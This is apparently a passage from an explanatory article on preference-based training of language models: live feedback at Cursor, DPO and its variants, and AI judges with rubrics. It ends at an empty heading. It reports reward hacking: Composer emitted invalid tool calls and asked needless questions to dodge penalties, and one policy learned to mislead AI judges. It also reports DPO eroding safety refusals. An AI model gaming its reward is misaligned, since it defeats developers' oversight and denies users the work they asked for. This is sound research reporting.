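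Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting it has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

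The second way Composer exploited the reward was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some such questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one a worse choice than editing. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

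Composer, like Tab, learned to do nothing when acting would probably be penalized, because doing nothing scores 0. Tab's reward was meant to teach this, since a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But doing nothing is a failure when a programmer has asked Composer to fix a bug, because the bug is still there.

Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes such cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when they aren't getting what they asked for. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is plausible, but it holds only if users' annoyance lowers the reward. In the case of the clarifying questions it evidently didn't, or not by enough, and Cursor's staff had to find the problem on a chart.

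Composer's training also shows that engineers still have to design a scoring method when there is no reward model. Users don't give numeric scores, so engineers decide which actions to record, how long an edit must survive and what to discard, and these rules turn behaviour into a score. Both of Composer's tricks exploited these rules. Unlike a reward model, the rules can't score a response until a user has reacted to it. This avoids the errors a learned model makes on unfamiliar responses, but engineers can still misjudge what a reaction means.

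### Reactions that contain a correction

An accepted or rejected suggestion supplies very little information. Users often reveal much more by writing what they wanted or explaining what went wrong, and two systems from 2026 train on these responses.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers finally kept. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, then treats whatever is now between the two as the correct completion. A larger language model trims this to the part the programmer needed at the time, and an AI check removes faulty or unsafe examples. The completion model then trains to reproduce what is left, without using any reward.

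Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the higher acceptance rate didn't come just from making fewer suggestions, whereas Tab's largely did. Among outside users, acceptance was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained only on conventional data. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, about 2% of the requests that Tencent's 10,000 daily users made in one day. A correction seems to be worth many acceptances and rejections, although Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code programmers leave behind can be a quick hack.

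In a chat, the correction is often the user's next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The researchers then show the same model the complaint alongside the original question, and measure how probable each token of its reply is now. Each token's advantage is

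log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

If a superfluous word falls from a probability of 0.6 to 0.15, its advantage is −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. The "yes" keeps or gains probability. As in COACH, the feedback is relative to the current policy, but here each word gets its own feedback, and the policy itself infers what the person's reaction implies.

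The method also eases the shortage of ratings. In Meta's study, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. By contrast, about 70% of the conversations in the dataset used here contained a follow-up message, though the dataset was curated and ordinary traffic may have fewer. After training on 14,000 such conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters won 51.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, up from 49.3%. A smaller model rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. The training conversations were old logs with replies written by other models, and the researchers tested continuous adaptation only on simulated users, so how well the method works on live traffic is still unknown.

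### Policy gradients from comparisons alone

COACH and Tab need a judgement of each action. In theory, a policy can also be trained on comparisons between outcomes without fitting a reward model. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes a way to estimate the gradient by making a small random change to the policy and asking people whether the result is better.

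Each update has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters, and move the parameters a small distance μ in that direction.
2. Run the old and the changed policy N times each, which gives N pairs of outcomes.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the changed policy's outcome.
4. Convert each share into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is log(p / (1 − p)), so if 600 people out of 1,000 prefer the new outcome, the difference is 0.41.
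5. Average the differences, multiply by d/μ, and move the parameters along v by an amount proportional to the result. If the average is negative, they move the opposite way.

The algorithm uses a panel of M people to measure how much better one outcome is than another. A single person's choice gives a share of 0 or 1, which the formula in step 4 turns into minus or plus infinity, so the algorithm has to cap extreme values. The size of the difference matters because a policy that usually wins comparisons can still be worse on average. In one version of an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024), a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise. The risky action averages 1.81 but loses nine out of ten single comparisons.

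In that paper, Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by asking people to compare whole batches of outcomes. For tasks with a small, finite number of situations and actions, they prove that their algorithm finds the best policy in about as many trials as ordinary reinforcement learning needs when it has access to the reward. The proof assumes that people always identify the batch with the higher average.

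The guarantee for larger problems is much more expensive. Zhang and Ying prove that their method reaches a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε, which means that small changes no longer help much, after a number of human judgements of order

(d⁸ × H³ / ε⁵) × log(d / ε)

where H is the number of steps in a task. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the bound by more than 256. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, d⁸ alone is about 10⁷⁹. This is an upper limit, and real tasks may need far fewer judgements, but it offers no assurance that a language model could learn this way at an affordable cost. The guarantee is also local, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

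The method needs many ratings largely because of the factor d/μ in step 5. With 100 parameters and a μ of 0.1, the factor is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in the average difference becomes an error of 10 in the estimated gradient. A smaller μ would bring the estimate closer to the exact gradient if the judgements were perfect, but it also magnifies their errors.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, some with rewards or penalties, where the policy's moves went in the reverse direction 40% of the time. Each update used a million judgements, with 1,000 simulated people each judging 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned 1.94 on average, compared with 1.80 from fitting a reward model and training against it and 1.71 from DPO on fresh outcomes, each with a margin of 0.09. The lead over the reward model is small enough that their margins overlap. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that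 the number of judgements may limit the method's practical use.

A developer can avoid the panel by treating each choice as a reward, say +½ for the winner and −½ for the loser, and using the ordinary policy gradient. This needs only one judgement per pair, but it maximizes the chance of winning a comparison and would therefore prefer the safe action in the example above. (Asghari's team at Google DeepMind also ran a test without a reward model, using simulated raters.)

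### Where live learning is practical

Cursor's products are well suited to live training. Tab gets millions of requests an hour, and users react to its suggestions almost at once. Few products have that much traffic, and fewer still get a clear reaction to most of their output. A small company whose chatbot gets 10,000 messages a day and one rating per thousand would collect ten ratings a day, and could hardly run one useful update a month. Echo suggests that less traffic can be enough when each reaction carries more information, at least where users have to finish the job themselves and so provide the correct answer.

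Feedback has to arrive quickly because the policy needs reactions to its latest version. Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, which is fast enough for a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone checks the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since users would be judging finished work, and Cursor is adapting its training to this. If a task takes a week, a policy that waits for reactions can update about once a week.

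Long tasks also make it hard to tell which decision caused the outcome. If a programmer rejects a one-line suggestion, the problem is in that line, but if they abandon a day's work by an agent, any of several hundred steps might be the cause. A single reward for all those steps gives the policy very little to learn from per task. Dong and colleagues expect the same problem in projects that last days or weeks, because by then it is unclear which suggestion led to the final code.

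Finally, training on live ratings means experimenting on users. A policy-gradient method has to try outputs that may be bad to find out whether they are. A programmer can spot a bad code completion at a glance. Bad medical advice may harm a patient before anyone can rate it, and the patient may even rate it highly, just as chatbot users often reward flattery. Automatic tests before each release, like Cursor's, reduce the danger but catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The overnight bug in Ziegler's code affected only the researchers, but in a live system users could have been the first to find it.

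## The case for training directly on stored comparisons

Training on stored comparisons avoids experimenting on users, because people judge the responses before training begins and nobody has to react to what a half-trained policy writes. It also needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They used a little algebra to turn the RLHF objective into a loss that needs only the comparisons and the reference model.

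### From a reward to a policy and back

Suppose that the reward r is already known. For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

best policy's probability of y = reference model's probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of (reference probability × exp(r / β)) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, substitute the formula into the objective, which then becomes

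β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Here is a made-up prompt with only three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy's probability | log(best / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | +0.973 |
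| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.793. Nobody can compute Z for a real prompt, because it is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens alone.

DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

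r(y) = β log(best policy's probability of y / reference model's) + β log Z

In the example, log Z is 1.027, and adding it to each number in the last column gives back the rewards 2, 1 and 0. Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so log Z is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The difference between A and B is 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, the same as with their original rewards.

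The chance that a rater prefers A to B is therefore

sigmoid(β log(best policy's A / reference's A) − β log(best policy's B / reference's B))

The best policy is unknown, so DPO uses the policy being trained in its place and adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss shown earlier, which is an ordinary classification loss like the one for a spam filter. Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimizes this loss is the one RLHF would have reached.

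### One comparison at a time

Suppose a rater prefers A to B, and β is now 0.1. Each training step changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

β × (1 − implied chance that A wins) × (gradient of log probability of A − gradient of log probability of B)

The implied chance again starts at 50%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each response has its own adjustable score, and that the first step adds 0.5 to A's score and subtracts 0.5 from B's. A's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.326 and B's falls from 0.300 to 0.180. C, which wasn't compared with anything, slips from 0.500 to 0.494 because the probabilities must add up to 1. The implied chance that A wins is now 52.5%, so the next push is slightly weaker. If the policy had come to favour B instead, the push would have grown stronger. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

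With β at 0.1, raising the implied chance to 73% requires the odds of A against B to grow about 22,000-fold. In real text, that growth is spread over many tokens, so the change to each one is modest. If A and B are both 30 tokens long, the odds grow that much when each token of A becomes 18% more probable on average and each token of B 15% less probable.

### Where the reward model went

Any policy assigns each response an implicit reward, β log(policy's probability / reference model's probability), which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward can take this form, apart from a constant for each prompt.

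DPO therefore still fits a reward model, using the same comparisons and the same kind of loss. But the score comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to the response's tokens, so fitting the reward also changes the policy. DPO also avoids the mismatch that made Ziegler's shared network fail, because it has only one round of training, on the comparisons.

DPO removes the stage in which the policy writes new responses and something scores them. The policy could compute an implicit reward for a new response, but standard DPO does not include this step. A rater's choice between A and B affects other responses only through what the network generalizes from that pair.

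### What the developer saves

The case for DPO is mostly practical. RLHF training usually keeps the policy, the reference model and the reward model running, often with a fourth network that estimates the baseline. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Since the responses are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory. There is also little to tune. Rafailov's team barely adjusted β, and in their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF.

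DPO works best when the stored responses resemble what the reference model would write. Developers who use a public dataset often have no access to the model that wrote its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the preferred responses, then use it as the reference model.

Training without sampling new responses saves the most when each response is expensive to generate. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent, a model that answers hard questions by searching the web. An existing agent needed an average of 11 searches or other tool calls per question on 5,000 of their practice questions. Online reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters cost them about $350 in search fees for 50 training steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO training needed no searches. This comparison leaves out the searches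 used to produce the stored examples, but developers pay for those once and anyone can reuse the results. Stored examples also make a training run repeatable, whereas the live web changes between runs.

Defenders also argue that DPO removes a model whose errors the policy could exploit. In RLHF, any new response may contain text that the reward model overrates, and training then makes such text more common. DPO doesn't sample new responses during training, so it can't reinforce errors in this way. The policy can still overfit the labels, which led to a variant called IPO.

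### Variants for other labels and other machines

Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which raters always choose A. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite gap in reward, so the best DPO policy gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Such pairs are common, because most datasets record one judgement per pair. Even if 80% of people would choose A, a single label makes it look like 100%. A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but in practice developers stop its training before the scores become extreme, and the KL penalty then still has some force. DPO loses that protection. IPO maximizes the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1, and its loss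 for each pair is

(log[policy's A / reference's A] − log[policy's B / reference's B] − 1 / (2β))²

With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops increasing the odds of A against B once they have grown about 148-fold, whereas the DPO loss keeps increasing them indefinitely. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds more to a Bradley–Terry reward than raising it from 50% to 60% (0.70 against 0.41). In IPO, the rise from 50% to 60% counts ten times as much as the rise from 98% to 99%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses an IPO loss because a bounded preference can't outweigh the KL penalty.

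Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if a loss in the family that includes DPO and IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model already matched people's preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, 70% of raters prefer A, and the reference model already writes A 70% of the time. With β at 1, DPO raises A to 84%. But a perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning would also end at 84%, so the problem comes from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, not from leaving out the reward model.

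Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than a comparison. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO takes the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, subtracts a baseline estimated from other examples in the batch, and puts the result through a sigmoid. Training pushes good responses above the baseline and bad ones below it. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so a response labeled good but very improbable under the policy has little effect, which helps if the label was a mistake. With models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. Most of its labels came from splitting comparisons, with each winner marked good and each loser bad, so they may be cleaner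 than real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the team kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, KTO's win rate was 63% and DPO's was 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

KTO can train directly on the ratings that chatbot users leave. Meta could have tried it on its hearts, though somebody would have had to decide whether a message without a heart counts as bad. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested an even simpler method, a policy gradient with a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. It matched DPO on six of seven models and fell behind on the largest, which suggests that learned scores add less than one might think when the responses are fixed.

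Direct methods also work for robots, although "direct" can be misleading. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained simulated robots on 100 to 500 human comparisons per task. Their loss measures how far the policy's actions are from those in two recorded clips, and moves the policy closer to the preferred clip than to the other. They also trained a second model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used it to label a much larger collection of clips that nobody had compared. The policy matched or beat policies trained with reward models, but it still learned mostly from a model's predictions of what people would prefer. The second model output a choice instead of a score, and it needed an extra penalty to stop it from strongly preferring one of two nearly identical clips.

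*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses no such predictor. It trains diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement over a fixed number of steps. The probability of a sequence of refinements is the product of its steps' probabilities, much as a response's probability is the product of its tokens', so the DPO loss needs only a sum of log ratios over the steps. People compare whole attempts at a task because judging every small movement would take too long. The method then makes the crude assumption that each step of the better attempt was probably better than the matching step of the worse one. A more conservative version of the loss limits the effect of wrong labels, and the robots still performed well when 30% of the labels were corrupted.

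### When the preferred response becomes less probable

Training made A more probable in the three-response example, but in real DPO training the preferred response often becomes less probable. The loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B, so it improves even if A's probability halves, as long as B's falls by more, such as 90%. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

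A drop in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. In the table of three responses, raters would usually choose B over C, yet the best policy gives B slightly less probability than the reference model does, because A is better than both. The danger depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin's team studied the simplest case they could, training a model on a single prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement and takes a one-token answer.

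| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that rose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | included "Yes" |

These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The first is harmless, since a lower-case "yes" means the same thing. In the other three, training the model to choose between two similar answers made it more likely to give an answer with the opposite meaning.

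The preferred response can become less likely because responses share parameters. In the worked example, each response has its own score, which guarantees that A rises. In a language model, the same internal vector sets the scores of all the possible next tokens. Suppose, as a simplification, that tokens differ only on a scale of agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. The only way to raise No relative to Never is to push the model towards agreement. If No starts at 0.80 and the other two at 0.10 each, a push of one unit leaves No at 0.51, Never at 0.02 and Yes at 0.47. The loss has fallen because the odds of No against Never have improved from 8 to 1 to about 22 to 1, but Yes is now almost as likely as No. Real models have thousands of such dimensions, but Razin and colleagues show mathematically that the preferred response's probability tends to fall more when the two responses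 are more alike in the model's internal representation.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on data the model never trained on, and also attributes it to pairs whose two responses are close in meaning. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, as intended. It also raised the probability of responses with similar meanings, so in a large dataset an update for one pair can disturb others.

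This can undo safety training. When Razin's team used direct training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the damage by scoring each pair on how similarly the model represented its two responses and removing the most similar pairs. This filtering worked better than a common remedy, adding a loss term that trains the policy to imitate preferred responses. However, it discards human comparisons, and close pairs may be the ones that teach fine distinctions.

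Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changed the loss instead. They point out that the DPO loss is identical if the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. That restricted penalty is lowest when each response has about 37% of its original probability, so it lowers the probabilities instead of keeping them where they started. Their SquaredPO loss uses a penalty that is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable on the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability on every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

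| Passes through the data | DPO: win rate against the starting model | SquaredPO: win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly prevented the decline, but the model it produced was barely better than the one it started from. On this evidence, a developer could do as well by stopping DPO after one pass. The main experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, with a β of 0.01, which penalizes change from the starting model very lightly.

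### Direct training in current recipes

Developers now tend to use direct training as one stage among several. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems that combine imitation, preference training and online reinforcement learning. Meta's use of DPO for small fixes to its character model fits this pattern.

OffSeeker is a useful example because its developers published their full training method. Zhou and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models. The trained model attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The team paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, making four pairs. After dropping any pair without a clear winner, they had about 21,000 comparisons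 for DPO.

Most of OffSeeker's ability came from the imitation stage. DPO added between 1 and 4 points on each of six tests. On a Chinese web-browsing test, it raised OffSeeker's score from 24.2 to 26.6, above the 25.5 scored by WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size. But WebExplorer, an agent of OffSeeker's size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on the same test. Excluding the general-assistant test GAIA, WebExplorer scored higher on three of the five tests that both agents took.

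With GAIA included, each agent did better on three of the six tests. Direct training takes few resources, but it leaves a gap on some of the hardest searches.

No person compared anything in this recipe.

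## The case for an AI judge given written criteria

The argument for using a language model as the judge, as OffSeeker does, accepts half of the case for a reward model, which is that people can't read everything a policy writes, so something else has to score it. But a general language model has already learned a great deal about what people consider good and bad writing. If it can follow instructions about what to look for, a developer can write those instructions instead of fitting a model to human ratings.

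### From written criteria to a number

Lambert reproduces an influential judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignoring their order and length. The judge must explain its assessment, then finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

A judge can also score one response at a time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model to rate summaries from 1 to 10 and calculated

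score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(7), for example, is the probability that the judge answers "7". If the judge gives 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. Two summaries whose likeliest rating is 7 can therefore still get different scores.

A rubric breaks the decision into parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is

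total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. Suppose the rubric for the beach post lists the first date as essential, the cycling as important, the man's nerves as optional, and invented details as a pitfall. A summary that covers all three points but invents a detail scores 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. One that mentions only the date and invents nothing scores 0.66. A developer who thinks inventing details is worse than omitting them has to change the weights. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This did better in Gunjal's tests, but it doesn't show how the judge weighs the criteria.

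People therefore choose the criteria and check the judge instead of comparing responses themselves. Lee's team checked its judge against stored human comparisons of summaries, and the judge agreed with people 78% of the time. Human raters agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such comparisons, but the team tested the judge only on pairs where the rater had been confident, which probably raised its agreement rate.

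Often a model writes the criteria as well. Gunjal's team trained policies on 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Policies trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI had a reference answer to work from and 32.0% when it didn't. Expert knowledge still seems to help, but it can come from a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

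### Three ways to use an AI's judgement

The most conservative arrangement changes only the source of the labels. An AI judge compares each pair of stored responses once, a reward model learns from its choices, and training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

Alternatively, the judge can score every new response during training. This removes the reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes, but the judge has to run constantly.

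Developers can also train the judge on human comparisons, which makes it a generative reward model. One described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads two responses, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. Developers can train such a judge with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. It is still a reward model fitted to human ratings, although it writes out its reasons.

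In 2023, Lee's team at Google compared the first two arrangements with human labels. They trained the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, with each source of reward and asked people to rank the results. The win rates are against the model before this training. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer, so the length-adjusted column estimates what the win rates would have been if both summaries had been equally long.

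| Source of the reward | Summaries | Summaries, length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human labels | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Reward model fitted to a large AI's labels | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Reward model fitted to a small AI's labels | 68% | 59% | not tested |
| The small AI's scores, used directly | 74% | 65% | 66% |

In direct comparisons, people liked the policies trained on the large AI's labels as much as those trained on human labels. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

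The last two rows use the same small judge. When people compared the two policies' summaries side by side, they preferred those from the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment. The reward model seems to have lost some of the judge's information, either by copying the judge imperfectly or by going out of date. But Lee's team did not report a side-by-side test of direct AI scores against human labels, and the difference between 74% and 73% is little evidence that either is better. The tasks were also simple and the policy was small, so the result is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones in that setting, but weaker evidence for anything harder.

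### Checklists against reward models

Gunjal's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts. Its HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, when the judge used rubrics than when it simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The team also didn't test a fitted reward model.

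*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does make that comparison. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a language model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail. A judge with 72 billion parameters then scored two new answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores per item, and short programs checked items such as word counts. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one in a DPO training pair. The researchers repeated the process using two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred answers, and also using the same judge without a checklist.

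| Test | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

The first three tests measure whether a model meets specific requirements, and the checklist did best on all of them. The last two use general requests, and Skywork did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length cuts that lead from 8.6 points to 4.4. The title is therefore too strong, although the checklist was the only method that improved every score.

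The judge without a checklist improved none of them. In one example, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. With a checklist asking whether the text was an accurate translation, the judge gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0. Even a capable model evidently needs good criteria.

### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

Two experiments in 2026 trained some judges to answer immediately, much as a conventional reward model does, and others to reason first. Both experiments used a larger model in place of human raters.

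*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. Policies trained with judges that answered immediately all scored well with their own judge and badly with the reference. Giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent this. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the reference, but the researchers read the output of the most successful one and found that it had learned to mislead AI judges instead of answering the request. It also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a different AI is the judge. High scores from an AI judge are therefore weak evidence of quality, including the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores in the checklist experiment.

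Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reference judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, picked the story with more votes in 79% of pairs. The smaller judges learned from its verdicts. Those that reasoned before answering agreed with the verdicts more often on stored stories, but those that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

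Differences in how the judges were trained may explain why these results seem to conflict. Liu's reasoning judges had first imitated the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers left that step out, the policies got worse by the reference's standard, just as they did with judges that answered immediately. Raychev's reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate, because their reference gave only verdicts. Perhaps reasoning helps mainly when it brings the judge closer to the reference. Neither experiment shows which policy people would prefer.

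### What developers report using

Recent technical reports describe a move away from reward models that output only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping such models altogether. For tasks without checkable answers, its developers use rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The developers say this needs only a small set of human annotations, but give no figures with that claim.

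Others rely more openly on human comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on data that includes human preferences and votes from a public chatbot arena. NVIDIA chose this design because earlier work had found that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and averaged the judge's scores on separate criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also describes a judge trained on preference pairs, along with a rubric judge that grades research reports by marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

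Several developers combine different kinds of scorers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Its developers consider the generative ones harder to exploit but noisier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how software will respond to an agent. A judge using five criteria supplies 90% of the reward, and exact checks supply the other 10% to limit exploitation of the judge.

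*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the systems with rubric-like criteria, but warns that developers often only partly document these practices. The reports mostly cover models with public weights, so they provide little evidence about what the makers of closed models do.

### Cost

AI labels cost much less than human ones. Using 2023 prices, Lee's team estimated that an AI comparison of two summaries cost $0.06, including a second query with the order reversed, while a human comparison cost $0.67. At those rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in their summary dataset would have cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

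An AI judge compares less favourably with a reward model, which reads a response once and outputs a number. If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and the rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, checking each criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts. In the checklist experiment, grading took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, while training the policy took about three hours. Liu's team needed as many processors for a reasoning judge as for the policy. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, calls this kind of scoring a primary bottleneck.

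Developers can reduce the compute an AI judge needs. Averaging five attempts instead of 25 cut the checklist grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. NVIDIA trained its newer judge to reason more briefly. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, but comparing each response with one fixed answer, as Nemotron 3.5 and Step 3.5 Flash do, takes 16. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model borrowed from exam design to select criteria, so the judge doesn't have to check them all. A small reward model will probably still need much less compute per score.

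### Bias and inherited errors

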